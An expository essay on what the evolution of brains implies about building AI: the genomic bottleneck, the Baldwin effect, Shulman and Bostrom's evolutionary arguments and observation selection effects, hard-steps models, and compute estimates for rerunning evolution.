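Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) lean strongly towards the data side in *Direct-fit to nature*. They describe evolution as a blind fitting process that adapts organisms to their surroundings without representing how those surroundings work. They think brains learn similarly, by adjusting an enormous number of connections until behaviour improves. They call this *direct fit*.

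Hasson and colleagues base their argument on the distinction between interpolation, predicting within the range of one's data, and extrapolation, predicting beyond it. If the data are a few points from a short stretch of a parabola, only a model with the parabola's formula will predict what happens further along. If the points cover the whole range densely, a flexible model without the formula can predict well by filling the gaps between neighbouring points. Psychologists usually study the first situation, with a few carefully controlled stimuli. Hasson and colleagues argue that life is closer to the second, because a brain takes in so much varied experience that interpolation covers most of what it encounters.

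Hasson and colleagues give the example of FaceNet, a face-recognition network with 140 million parameters. Its developers trained it on 200 million images of eight million people, and it then recognised people who were not among them. Hasson and colleagues say the network would do worse on East Asian faces if its training images showed only Western ones, much as people have trouble with faces from unfamiliar populations. They also predict that training it on about 5,000 people, roughly the number a person knows by sight, would make its performance more like a human's. Both claims fit their view that a network's abilities depend heavily on the range of its training data.

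But FaceNet is a convolutional network. Its engineers built in the assumption that position doesn't matter before training began, so its success is evidence for dense data combined with a good architecture. Hasson and colleagues accept that architectures, learning rules and objectives vary widely between networks, and that direct-fit models still fall short on some high-level tasks. Their view explains why a simple design could be enough for a developer with plenty of data, but not which simple design to use.

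People learn to recognize faces from far fewer examples than FaceNet was trained on. If their ancestors' experience makes up part of the difference, as Zador argues, it has to reach each person through the genome.

### Six billion bits

Zador compared the size of the human genome with that of a complete wiring list for the brain. The genome has about 3 billion nucleotides, the letters of DNA, and each carries at most two bits because there are four kinds. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with at least 1,000 synapses, or connections to other neurons. Identifying one neuron takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits, and the list needs one such entry for every synapse.

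| | Number of items | Bits per item | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genome | 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides | 2 | 6 × 10⁹ |
| Wiring list | 10¹⁴ synapses | 37 | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ |

The list is about 600,000 times too long to fit in the genome. Zador puts the gap at six orders of magnitude or more, which is slightly higher than these figures give. Diamond's *DNA to AI*, a press release from Zador's institution, gives 400,000. The order of entries in a neuron's list doesn't matter, which saves about nine bits per synapse, while recording the strength of each connection would add a few. Neither adjustment comes close to closing the gap, even though the calculation already assumes that the genome describes only the brain.

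The genome of a small enough animal can hold a complete list of which neurons connect to which. For the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, that list takes about 90,000 bits, and the genome can hold about 200 million. Zador notes that the wiring is largely the same in every worm of an inbred strain.

The human genome is too small to specify an arbitrary wiring diagram for the brain. Its six billion bits can distinguish at most 2 to the power of 6 billion brains, a minute fraction of the possible ones. But the brains it can specify can still be large and intricate, because the length of a rule doesn't depend on how many neurons follow it. "Connect to your four nearest neighbours" produces a grid of any size, and the nine weights of the convolutional filter would work as well on an image of a million pixels as on one of 1,024. Real neurons carry surface molecules that help growing fibres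 find their targets, so a rule can also specify connections between neurons with particular markers. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024), from Zador's laboratory, also concludes that brain development follows orderly rules rather than a list of individual connections.

Zador calls this limit the *genomic bottleneck* and suspects that it is useful. In the terms used above, a small genome limits estimation error because it has room only for patterns that recur, not for the accidents of particular ancestors' lives. His evidence is that genome size varies widely between species. The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large as ours, so ours could presumably have been larger if that had helped. This is weak support, because even a genome 40 times larger would be some 15,000 times too small for a human wiring list, and our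 ancestors would still have needed rules.

The genome is also small by the standards of software, at about 750 megabytes. But a short rule can specify a network that takes an enormous amount of computation to find. Zador himself gives the example of a rule that says to find the network that plays Go best, given the rules of the game. A genome could be short for the same reason, because it leaves most of the work to development and learning.

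A short description can also be hard to find, like the four-digit code mentioned earlier. There are 4 to the power of 3 billion possible genomes of human length, so no search could have tried more than a tiny fraction of them. Evolution succeeded because it didn't need to try more. A much shorter genome makes it easier to see what can help such a search.

### Learning as a guide to evolution

In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, Hinton and Nowlan (1987) simulated a case designed to be very hard for evolution. Each organism has a network with 20 possible connections and one gene for each. The network is useless unless all 20 are right, so an organism with 19 correct genes is no better off than one with none. Without learning, evolution can find the right one of the 2²⁰ (1,048,576) combinations only by chance.

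Hinton and Nowlan then gave each gene three versions. Version 1 creates the connection, which is correct in this example, and version 0 leaves it out. The third version, "?", installs a switch, and the organism tries random settings of its switches during its life. Once it finds the good network, it keeps those settings.

*Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) gives the settings as 1,000 organisms per generation and 1,000 trials per life. At the start, half of the genes are "?", a quarter are 1 and a quarter are 0. The chance that an organism has no wrong gene is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 per cent, so the first generation contains about three such organisms, any of which might find the good network by luck.

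Those that find it sooner have more offspring. Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, write the fitness as

1 + 19(1 − g/1,000),

where *g* is the trial on which the organism succeeds. Success on trial 100 is worth 18.1, success on trial 900 is worth 2.9, and an organism that never succeeds gets 1. Fewer switches usually mean earlier success, so correct genes spread, although nothing that an organism learns ever enters its genes. An organism with most of its genes right now has an advantage, whereas without learning it had none. Hinton and Nowlan compare this to looking for a needle in a haystack when somebody tells you that you are getting close.

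According to Houghton, the wrong genes disappear within about 20 generations, which takes 20,000 organisms instead of a million or so. In Hinton and Nowlan's runs without learning, evolution never solved the problem.

Learning, however, reduces the number of organisms needed, not the number of trials. If 20,000 organisms each make up to 1,000 trials, they may make as many as 20 million in total, far more than the number of combinations. Learning helps because a trial within a life takes far fewer resources than growing a new organism, and Hinton and Nowlan argue that it can be almost as useful to the search. In the product *N* × *c*, learning lowers the number of candidates, *N*, and raises the computation needed for each lifetime, *c*. Anyone who reruns evolution on a computer has to simulate every candidate and the trials in its lifetime.

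Fontanari and Santos object that the original simulation, which people cite as a demonstration of the Baldwin effect, shows only that an ability to learn is useful. In its graphs, wrong genes vanish but many "?" genes remain, whereas the Baldwin effect proper requires the learned network to become inborn. They therefore ran their own simulations until every organism had the same genes. With learning, the fully inborn network took over in about one run in six, after roughly 2,000 generations on average. They estimate the chance without learning at about one in ten million, extrapolating from runs with more favourable starting conditions.

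So the effect is real, but in this model it usually leaves some switches to be set by learning. Hinton and Nowlan had explained that an organism with only two or three open switches sets them correctly within a few trials, so it gains almost nothing by inheriting the answer. Fontanari and Santos found that the network is less likely to become inborn when learning is easy, and also when learning is very hard, because then almost no organism succeeds. The genome may therefore lack a great deal of what people know because they can learn it easily, and its size is a poor guide to how much an adult mind needs.

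How much this matters for real brains depends on the kind of problem evolution faced. Hinton and Nowlan say the effect is of little interest if small genetic improvements already lead to the solution, and Fontanari and Santos doubt that nature contains many structures that are useless until complete. For learning to help, the organism must also recognise the good network when it finds it, and Hinton and Nowlan point out that this ability must evolve first. The equivalent in AI is the reward function, the rule that scores outcomes as good or bad.

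Cooperation, like learning, can reward partial solutions. Houghton simulated agents that couldn't learn and put them into random groups of four. A group succeeded if, for each of the 20 genes, at least one member had the correct version. The average number of correct genes quickly rose from 6 to 16, then slowly approached 20. Cooperation made the full solution much easier to find, though it still took 20 bits to specify.

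### Passing a network through a small genome

Evolution would be faster still if organisms could write what they learn into their genes. Hinton and Nowlan explain that this is hard even in principle, because one would have to work backwards from the desired brain, through learning and development, to the genes that would have produced it. The calculation is manageable for artificial networks. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) used it in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* to test how well a small genome can specify a large network. Zador and Alexei Koulakov led the work.

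The method uses two networks. The larger one, the p-network (for "phenotype"), does the task. The smaller one, the g-network, stands in for the genome. Every neuron in the p-network has a binary label, which loosely represents the molecular markers on its surface. The g-network takes the labels of two neurons as input and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Applied to every pair, it can generate the whole p-network from far fewer numbers than the p-network contains.

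Training alternates between the two:

1. Train the p-network on its task for a while.
2. Train the g-network to reproduce the p-network's new weights.
3. Generate a fresh set of weights from the g-network, and start again from those.

In the image experiments, the researchers repeated this 500 times. In the early rounds they mixed the generated weights with the trained ones, because an untrained g-network produced deep networks that could not learn at all. At the end they measured how well a newly generated p-network performed before any training of its own. A network with random weights would get about 10 per cent right on either image task.

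| Task | Parameters in the p-network | Compression | Correct before training | Correct after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | 1,369,738 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| Small colour photographs | 1,369,738 | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

In the second row, 613 numbers generate the more than 600,000 weights of a network that recognizes most handwritten digits before any training of its own. Shuffling the generated weights reduced performance to chance, so their arrangement mattered, not just their typical size. Networks that played the video game BeamRider kept nearly all of their skill at compressions of up to about 3,500-fold.

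These ratios are well short of 600,000. Shuvaev and colleagues argue that the method should scale, since label length grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. Two 37-digit labels would be enough to name any pair of neurons in a human brain. Label length sets a lower limit on the size of the g-network, but we can't infer from it how large the network would have to be for the resulting brain to work.

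For the digit images, the researchers also helped the g-network by encoding each input pixel's position so that neighbouring pixels had similar labels, which provided information about spatial layout. The photograph network was convolutional from the start. As in FaceNet, people had supplied the architecture, and the g-network compressed the weights within it.

### A head start or faster learning

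Zador argued in 2019 that inherited structure lets animals learn quickly. The photograph experiment only partly supports this. Generated networks started at a much higher level, but from there they improved at the same rate as a randomly initialised network that had been trained to that level. The inherited weights saved only the data needed to reach the starting point, which surprised the researchers.

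They next tested whether the compressed weights would help on a different task. A g-network trained on handwritten digits did not help with recognising clothes, and the network it generated learned slightly more slowly than one that started from random weights. The researchers suspect that digits are too simple to require general knowledge of images. Transfer from photographs to pictures of house numbers worked much better. Ordinary transfer, which copies all the trained weights, cut training from about 20 passes through the data to one. Transfer through the g-network did equally well with roughly a hundredth as many parameters.

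When only the first layer was copied, the compressed version reached 50 per cent correct after about 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 for a direct copy. Copying only the last two layers made the network learn more slowly than it would have from a random start. Early layers in such networks respond to simple features that many images share, while late layers are specific to the categories in the training set. A genome that kept the general features and dropped the category-specific ones would be more useful to a descendant in a changed environment. Grimmer makes the same point with the example of inborn edge detection and inborn knowledge of snakes.

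An experiment with HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal, gives the best evidence that compression can improve a solution. Without compression, the animal often learned to tumble along on its head or slide on its back, which earned a good reward. With the network's weights compressed about fivefold, it ran normally from the first episode. When the researchers increased gravity by half, both versions did badly at first, but the compressed one recovered much faster because it didn't have to unlearn an odd way of moving. The network had only 6,092 parameters, so it is unclear whether the result extends to larger networks.

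Later work has mostly developed the method. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a version in which the genome stores a probability distribution for each connection's strength instead of one fixed value. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) applies the idea to networks that gain new modules as they work through a series of tasks. With direct training, the weights of the most recent modules became much more complex, while the generated weights stayed simple throughout. Complexity was measured by rank, the number of independent patterns needed to build up a table of weights. The paper presents this result as a sign that the bottleneck discourages overfitting. But any small generator would be expected to produce simple weights, so better results on new tasks would be stronger evidence.

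Shuvaev and colleagues gave all of these g-networks an advantage that natural selection lacked by using gradient descent in both loops and letting the trained weights alter the genome directly, which they acknowledge is biologically unrealistic. They expect the net effect to resemble Darwinian evolution, but they didn't measure how many generations of mutation and selection it would take to find the same 613 numbers. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) discusses an experiment by Stöckl, Lang and Maass that is closer to evolution in this respect. They applied evolutionary strategies to the probabilities that one type of cell connects to another nearby, and obtained networks that could carry out basic computations and control movement without any learning.

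Engineers can use gradients, so they may be able to find good wiring rules much more efficiently than evolution did. But the genomic bottleneck algorithm depends on ordinary training. In every round, the g-network copies weights that training has already improved, within an architecture that people chose. If training can't produce a network that does the task, the g-network has no useful weights to compress.

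## What the evolution of intelligence says about how hard it is to build

Hinton and Nowlan simulated evolution on a search problem with only one good solution. Nobody knows whether designing the human brain was a problem of that kind. Evolution still produced the brain without foresight, and several authors conclude that engineers should be able to solve the same design problem.

### If evolution could do it

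In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1976) noted that the number of possible designs for a machine grows exponentially with the number of parts. A machine with twelve parts, each of which can be any of ten kinds, has a trillion possible designs. A designer who chooses the parts in four separate groups of three has to check only 4,000 combinations, though the result will usually be worse than the best possible machine. Moravec thought that evolution and technology both work in stages like this. Evolution built molecules into cells, cells into organs and organs into animals. He inferred that designing something equal to anything that evolved is "not an impossibly difficult task".

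Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible, and Moravec thought people managed it once they had enough power for the weight. He estimated that the computers of his day were about a million times too slow to match human vision, and that the gap could close within ten years. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a reply from the files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, agrees that intelligent machines are possible but disputes that computing power was what the field lacked. According to the reply, existing computers might be enough if somebody programmed them well, and there was no guarantee that the ideas of the time would be adequate even with a billion times the processing power.

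The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* uses the history of flight to test this kind of reasoning. In its data, the date when engines matched bird muscle in power for their weight was a good guide to when people would fly. This is evidence against the view of the essay's imaginary sceptic, who argues that because birds took billions of generations to evolve, engineers may have to breed flying machines too, improving the blueprints after each generation of crashes. Flight is only one technology, though, and an engine's power is much easier to compare with a muscle's than a computer's is with a brain's.

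The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument its best-known form. In *The Singularity* (2010), he argued that evolution produced human-level intelligence, and that if evolution could do that, people can produce AI before long, by which he meant within centuries. He supported the second premise by pointing out that evolution works without intelligence or forethought, so people, who have both, should be much faster. He also noted that one could resist the argument by claiming that evolution needed a history too complex for anyone to duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck.

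### Two arguments with different premises

Shulman and Bostrom noticed that Chalmers's second premise can rest on two different reasons, and they wrote out an argument for each.

| | Argument from problem difficulty | Argument from evolutionary algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Evolution produced human intelligence | Evolution produced human intelligence |
| How hard it was | If so, producing it was "non-hard" for evolution | If so, producing it was "non-hard" for evolution |
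| From evolution to people | If it was non-hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers | Computers will before long be fast enough to recreate the relevant natural selection |
| From possible to actual | If it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably do it before long | No further premise |
| Conclusion | Engineers will produce human-level AI before long | Evolutionary algorithms will produce human-level AI before long |

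Only the argument from evolutionary algorithms requires repeating evolution's search. The argument from problem difficulty avoids the enormous computation that Shulman and Bostrom expected a rerun to take, but it depends on a premise about engineers' skill that biological evidence can't support.

In the slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman suggests treating evolution's success as an upper limit on difficulty, because people can plan their search. People have managed fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission, all of which were beyond evolution. But evolution has also produced things that people can't. No engineer can build a machine that does everything a housefly does, including reproduce. These examples don't settle whether people can build intelligence, and the best evidence on that is how AI research has gone.

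Both arguments also rely on the premise that intelligence was not hard to evolve, meaning that it evolves on most planets with life. This seems to follow from the fact that it evolved on Earth, and the same inference works for most other traits.

### One planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰

Shulman compares intelligence with sonar. Bats have sonar, so it probably isn't absurdly difficult to evolve. If it were, we would not expect to find it on the one planet we have examined. The same reasoning fails for intelligence because any observers must be on a planet where intelligence evolved, however difficult that was.

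In Shulman and Bostrom's Hard Intelligence scenario, only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces human-level intelligence. A large enough universe would still contain some civilisations, and each would find that evolution had produced intelligence on its own planet. Their members could make Chalmers's argument with a true first premise, but they would be wrong to think that evolution usually produces intelligence. This is an *observation selection effect*, a bias that arises because only worlds with observers can be observed.

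If Hard Intelligence is true, a rerun of evolution would almost never produce general intelligence, so the argument from evolutionary algorithms fails. The argument from problem difficulty would also lose its support, but its conclusion might still be true, since engineers have built things with no precedent in biology, such as nuclear reactors.

How much we can infer from our own existence about how hard intelligence is to build depends on a disputed question about probability. Someone who accepts the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA) treats their own position as a random draw from a group of observers, called the reference class, which might contain all members of evolved civilisations. The *self-indication assumption* (SIA) adds that, other things being equal, an observer's own existence is a reason to favour hypotheses on which many observers exist.

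Suppose that the universe contains 1,000 planets with life, and that two theories seem equally likely at first. Intelligence evolves on 100 of these planets under the Easy theory and on only one under the Hard theory. All civilisations are the same size, and you know only that you belong to a civilisation.

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 50% | 50% |
| Share of civilisations that see success at home | 100% | 100% |
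| Number of civilisations | 100 | 1 |
| Probability after applying SSA | 50% | 50% |
| Probability after applying SSA with SIA | 99% | 1% |

With SSA alone, you learn nothing, because under both theories everyone in the reference class sees what you see. With SIA, you multiply each starting probability by the number of observers in your situation, and the odds become 100 to 1.

SSA doesn't specify a reference class, and the answer depends on which one is used. If the class also included animals on planets where no civilisation arose, belonging to a civilisation would be evidence for the Easy theory, because a larger share of the class would belong to one if that theory were true. Shulman and Bostrom mostly use a class of evolved intelligent beings, for which the selection effect is strongest.

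SIA supports the evolutionary argument almost conclusively, and the main objection to SIA is that this support is too strong. In the original scenario, applying SIA multiplies the odds of Non-hard Intelligence over Hard Intelligence by roughly 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Biological evidence favouring Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one would reduce that factor only to 10⁹⁷⁶. A principle that can outweigh almost any biological evidence is hard to trust on a biological question. Shulman and Bostrom mention the even stranger implication that anyone who gives any nonzero probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must be certain of it after applying SIA.

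SIA doesn't favour the easiest possible evolution, however, because it counts only observers who see what we see, an old planet and an apparently empty sky. If intelligence appeared quickly everywhere, few civilisations would be on a planet that took 4.5 billion years to produce them, and older civilisations might have settled Earth before people existed. Shulman and Bostrom therefore think that intelligence could evolve some orders of magnitude less often than once per solar system.

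In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers says he is fairly sympathetic to the self-indication assumption (SIA). But he treats the evolutionary argument as secondary because of the doubts about selection effects and complexity. He relies mainly on the possibility of emulating a brain, which doesn't depend on how lucky evolution was.

Someone who rejects SIA needs evidence that the selection effect doesn't guarantee we would find. When things evolved on Earth is one kind, and the existence of intelligent animals that are not our ancestors is another.

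### Counting lucky steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that intelligent life is rare. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) explains that he compared the age of the Earth with the expected life of the Sun, about 10 billion years. The time evolution typically takes to produce observers has no obvious connection with the life of a star, so it would be a coincidence if the two were similar. Evolution's typical time is therefore probably much shorter or much longer than the Sun's life. If it were much shorter, we should expect to find ourselves on a young Earth. We don't, so Carter concluded that it is much longer and that we are among the rare exceptions.

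He attributed the delay to a few *hard steps*. A hard step is a necessary event whose average waiting time, if conditions stayed favourable forever, would exceed the time for which the planet is habitable. Suppose there are *n* of them, they must happen in order, and step *i* has a small constant chance λᵢ of happening per year. The chance of completing them all by time *t* is then approximately

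λ₁λ₂…λₙ tⁿ / n!

Dividing this by the same expression for the whole habitable period, *T*, gives the share of successful planets that finish by time *t*:

(t / T)ⁿ.

The rates cancel, so on planets where intelligence evolves, the timetable depends on the number of hard steps and very little on the difficulty of each one. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this with an example from the economist Robin Hanson. Someone has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only about successful attempts. Without the time limit, the locks would take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In the successful attempts, the three hardest locks each take about the same time, roughly 0.2 or 0.3 hours, and they still would if one of them normally took a million years.

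The number of hard steps, *n*, does affect when intelligence is likely to appear. Carter's later paper, *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), gives the average finishing time on planets where intelligence evolves as *n*/(*n* + 1) of the habitable period. If Earth is typical of these planets, *n* is roughly the time evolution took divided by the time left. With 4.5 billion years gone and 5.5 billion to go, that gives about one hard step. Later work suggested that the brightening Sun will make Earth uninhabitable in only about 1.1 billion years, which raises the estimate to about four.

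One planet's history gives only a loose estimate of the number of hard steps. If there were seven, about 21 per cent of the planets that evolve intelligence would do so as early as Earth did, so seven is quite possible. If there were a hundred, the share would be about three in ten billion. This rules out a history in which evolution needed a long series of extraordinary strokes of luck to get from bacteria to people. Hard Intelligence remains possible, because a single step with odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would produce the same timetable as a single step with odds of one in a hundred.

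The model also implies that probably no more than one hard step occurred in the last six million years, since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. If the arrival of humans was the last hard step, the others should be scattered at random over the preceding 4.5 billion years. With seven steps in all, the chance that another fell within those six million years is below 1 per cent.

Mills and colleagues question whether there were any hard steps. The eight earlier publications they compare all list the origin of life and the appearance of *Homo sapiens* as candidates. Six list the origin of eukaryotes (the complex cells that make up animals and plants), five list oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, and four list complex animal bodies. One reason for choosing such events is that each seems to have happened only once. But an event can look unique because every other lineage in which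 it happened has died out, so apparent uniqueness doesn't prove that it was improbable.

Carter dismissed the possibility that evolution is normally quick but was delayed, because he could think of no reason for such a delay. Mills and colleagues suggest that early Earth may have been unfit for eukaryotes and animals as well as for people, and that the necessary conditions appeared one after another over geological time. We would then live late in Earth's habitable period because people could not have lived here earlier. They present this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not a refutation of it. Their alternative weakens the inference that intelligence was unlikely to evolve because it arrived late, but one can accept it without believing that intelligence evolves easily.

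An argument that measures the difficulty of the brain's design in years may count delays unrelated to design. If a lack of oxygen delayed evolution for a billion years, that delay doesn't show how many designs evolution had to try, and engineers wouldn't face it.

In *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, Watson (2025) accepts that the environment caused long delays but keeps hard steps in his model. He puts about half a billion years between the first oxygen-releasing photosynthesis and an atmosphere containing much oxygen, and more than a billion between the first eukaryotes and large animals. His revised model has two or three hard steps. A rough version of the calculation subtracts 1.5 billion years of delays from the time evolution took, leaving 3 billion, and divides that by the 1.1 billion years Earth will remain habitable, which gives 2.7.

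Watson calls oxygen-releasing photosynthesis a good candidate for a hard step. He also makes a case for the origin of eukaryotes, though he wonders whether they were bound to appear once there was oxygen. Both came long before the first neuron. If these were the unlikely steps, intelligent life could be extremely rare even though the step from a simple nervous system to a clever animal was fairly easy. An AI developer has to deal only with that later step.

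Astronomers may be able to decide between the two accounts. Watson predicts that they may find planets with atmospheres like the early Earth's, but probably none with an oxygen-rich one like ours. According to Centauri Dreams's discussion of Mills and colleagues, if there are no hard steps, astronomers should find the full range of atmospheres, including oxygen-rich ones. We would learn about photosynthesis and cells from either result, but very little about brains.

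### Clever animals on other branches

The selection effect guarantees that everything necessary for human intelligence happened at least once among our ancestors, but not that anything similar happened in other lineages. Biologists call such independent repeats *convergent evolution*, and Moravec was already using them as evidence in the 1970s.

| Animal | Last common ancestor with humans | Reported behaviour |
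|---|---|---|
| Octopus | At least 560 million years ago | Pulled the cork out of a sunken fishbowl to reach a lobster |
| Crow | About 300 million years ago | Bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube |
| Elephant | About 100 million years ago | Stuffed mud into its bells before stealing bananas at night |

A crow named Betty solved a problem in an experiment without prior training, but the octopus example comes from a Cousteau film and the elephant example is an anecdote. Shulman and Bostrom also cite reviews that credit octopuses with memory and tool use and compare elephants with the non-human apes. Much of the octopus's ability must have evolved separately from ours, because the ancestor that people share with octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system.

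Suppose one theory implies that, on half of all planets with civilisations, descendants of such a worm produce an octopus-like intelligence outside the line leading to the observers. Another theory implies that this happens on one in a million of those planets. Under SSA, finding octopuses here favours the first theory by 500,000 to one, so the argument doesn't require SIA. Chalmers agrees that selection effects don't undercut this evidence.

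A third theory is that the worm's nervous system was extremely improbable, arising on one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, but had some unusual property that made it easy to extend into larger and cleverer brains. Intelligence then evolved readily in several of the worm's descendants. This theory predicts intelligence in octopuses just as well as the theory that intelligence is easy to evolve from any starting point. It also makes the worm's existence on Earth unsurprising, because every civilisation would descend from an animal with such a nervous system. Convergence is therefore strong evidence that intelligence was not very hard to evolve after the worm, but the worm's nervous system itself could still have been arbitrarily hard to evolve.

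Eyes show that the worry is reasonable. Image-forming eyes evolved perhaps 40 times, which makes them look easy to evolve. But all animals with eyes use proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, such as PAX6, and their common ancestor already had these. The lineages that evolved eyes therefore shared a head start that can't be seen in the finished eyes. According to Shulman and Bostrom, nervous systems evolved only once, and all the clever animals inherited theirs from that single origin.

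Evolution may have needed luck to produce a worm whose nervous system was easy to enlarge. That would be less of an obstacle to engineers, because they could study the worm's descendants. Shulman notes that animal nervous systems are easier to study than some other products of early luck. The roundworm *C. elegans* descends from the same ancestor as octopuses and people, so it may have inherited the property too. Researchers have completely mapped the connections in its nervous system, but they have had that map for decades, and the property might not be obvious in an animal that never evolved a large brain.

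The mammalian cortex is probably not the only brain arrangement that supports intelligence, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to build intelligence without copying it. Moravec pointed out that abilities that depend on the cortex in mammals depend on other forebrain regions in birds, the Wulst and the hyperstriatum. Slate Star Codex's *Neurons And Intelligence* quotes a scientific review that attributes differences in intelligence among mammals mainly to the number of cortical neurons, how tightly they are packed and how fast signals travel between them. Crows and parrots have very small brains, but their neurons are small, numerous and densely packed, which the review suggests might explain their intelligence. The bird and mammal arrangements are only partly independent, however, because these bird neurons belong to the pallium, a part of the forebrain that birds and mammals both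 inherited.

Similar behaviour can also come from methods that differ in how well they extend to other tasks. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of chess programs, which beat people at chess but can't easily be adapted to anything else. If octopus intelligence is like that, we can learn little about human intelligence from its separate origin. The behaviour in the table looks more flexible than a chess program's, but none of these animals has developed anything close to science.

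No other surviving species has reached the human level, so convergent evolution can't show how hard that level was to reach. The step from crow or chimpanzee to human may have been hard, or it may have been easy and still have happened only once among living species, because the first species to take it tends to prevent others from doing so. Humans have driven many species to extinction and are now the dominant tool users. The timing evidence is consistent with one hard step in the last six million years but doesn't require any.

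If the last step to human-level intelligence was easy, AI developers might have little warning between building a machine with the general intelligence of a mouse or a chimpanzee and building a human-level one, as Shulman points out. If it was hard, they could reach the chimpanzee's level and stay there for a long time, unable to learn what was missing from the behaviour of octopuses or crows.

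## What it would cost to rerun evolution, and what one lifetime costs

The argument from evolutionary algorithms works only if computers will become powerful enough to repeat natural selection. Forecasters measure the computation this would take in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. Published estimates for evolution range from below 10³⁹ to 10⁶⁰ FLOP. A human brain seems to need only about 10²⁴ FLOP to reach adulthood.

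### Insects, worms and neurons

Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons instead of organisms, because testing a candidate for intelligence plausibly means simulating its brain while it develops and learns. They multiplied an estimate of 10¹⁹ living insects by the 10⁵ neurons of a fruit fly, which is generous, since most small insects may have only a few thousand. They then raised the result from 10²⁴ neurons to 10²⁵ to allow for all other animals. Humans add little to the total, since before agriculture there were fewer than 10⁷ of them, with fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons altogether.

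They then assumed that this population lived for a billion years, which is longer than nervous systems have existed, and that the simulation should finish in one year. The computer therefore has to simulate a billion seconds of evolution every second. If one neuron takes *c* operations per simulated second, the computer needs a speed of

10²⁵ × 10⁹ × c = 10³⁴ c FLOP/s.

A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the total is about 3 × 10⁴¹ *c* FLOP. The value of *c* depends on how much detail a simulated neuron needs.

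| Model of a neuron | c | Speed for a one-year rerun (FLOP/s) | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁴² |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Electrically realistic neuron | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Neuron with many separate compartments | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ | 4 × 10⁵⁰ to 4 × 10⁵¹ |

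Shulman and Bostrom's published range is 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. The top agrees with the table, but the bottom seems to be a thousand times too low. They put the abstract models two or three orders of magnitude below the simple neuron's 1,000 operations per second, which leaves at least one operation per second. To get 10³¹, a neuron would have to perform only one operation every 17 minutes. Perhaps they subtracted the three orders of magnitude twice.

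The correction strengthens their case for pessimism. When they wrote, the fastest supercomputer ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful about every 6.7 years. A century at that pace would add 15 orders of magnitude and reach 10³¹ FLOP/s, almost exactly the published lower figure. Reaching 10³⁴ would take another 20 years.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, counted worms instead of insects. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning software with an impact at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. Her *evolution anchor* is the computation in all nervous systems from the first neurons to modern humans:

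10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s per animal = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The first factor rounds the roughly 600 million years since animals with neurons appeared. The other two describe nematodes, tiny worms so numerous that she estimated they together perform about as many operations per second as all seven billion people. Since large human populations are recent, she took a nematode as the average ancestor.

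Cotra's total is close to the corrected lower figure from Shulman and Bostrom, because both imply about 10²⁵ FLOP/s of nervous activity worldwide. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the two estimates assume different amounts of computation per neuron. Her 10⁴ FLOP/s, divided among the 302 neurons of *C. elegans*, is about 33 FLOP/s per neuron, while Shulman and Bostrom use one for their lower figure. Her figure for a human brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons, is 10,000 per neuron. If every neuron in Shulman and Bostrom's count needed 10,000 FLOP/s, the total would be 3 × 10⁴⁵ FLOP.

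Both calculations also count far more animals than belonged to our ancestors' species. Selection among ants affected the human genome only by giving our ancestors food and competitors. But someone rerunning evolution couldn't safely leave the ants out, because nobody would know in advance which lineage would produce a clever animal.

Elektor's *Is Energy Cost The Limiting Factor To Creating Artificial Intelligence?* reports a narrower calculation by the roboticist Alan Winfield. He traced human ancestry back to single cells and combined the energy use, population and breeding age at each stage. His minimum estimate is about 8,000 exajoules, some 15 times what humanity used in 2010. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so a brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs about 10¹³ operations for each joule the body uses. At the same efficiency, 8,000 exajoules would power about 10³⁵ FLOP, a million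 times less than Cotra's figure. The conversion is crude, since many of those ancestors had no neurons, but it suggests that the estimate depends heavily on whether one counts only human ancestors or also the other life around them.

### Who finds the architecture

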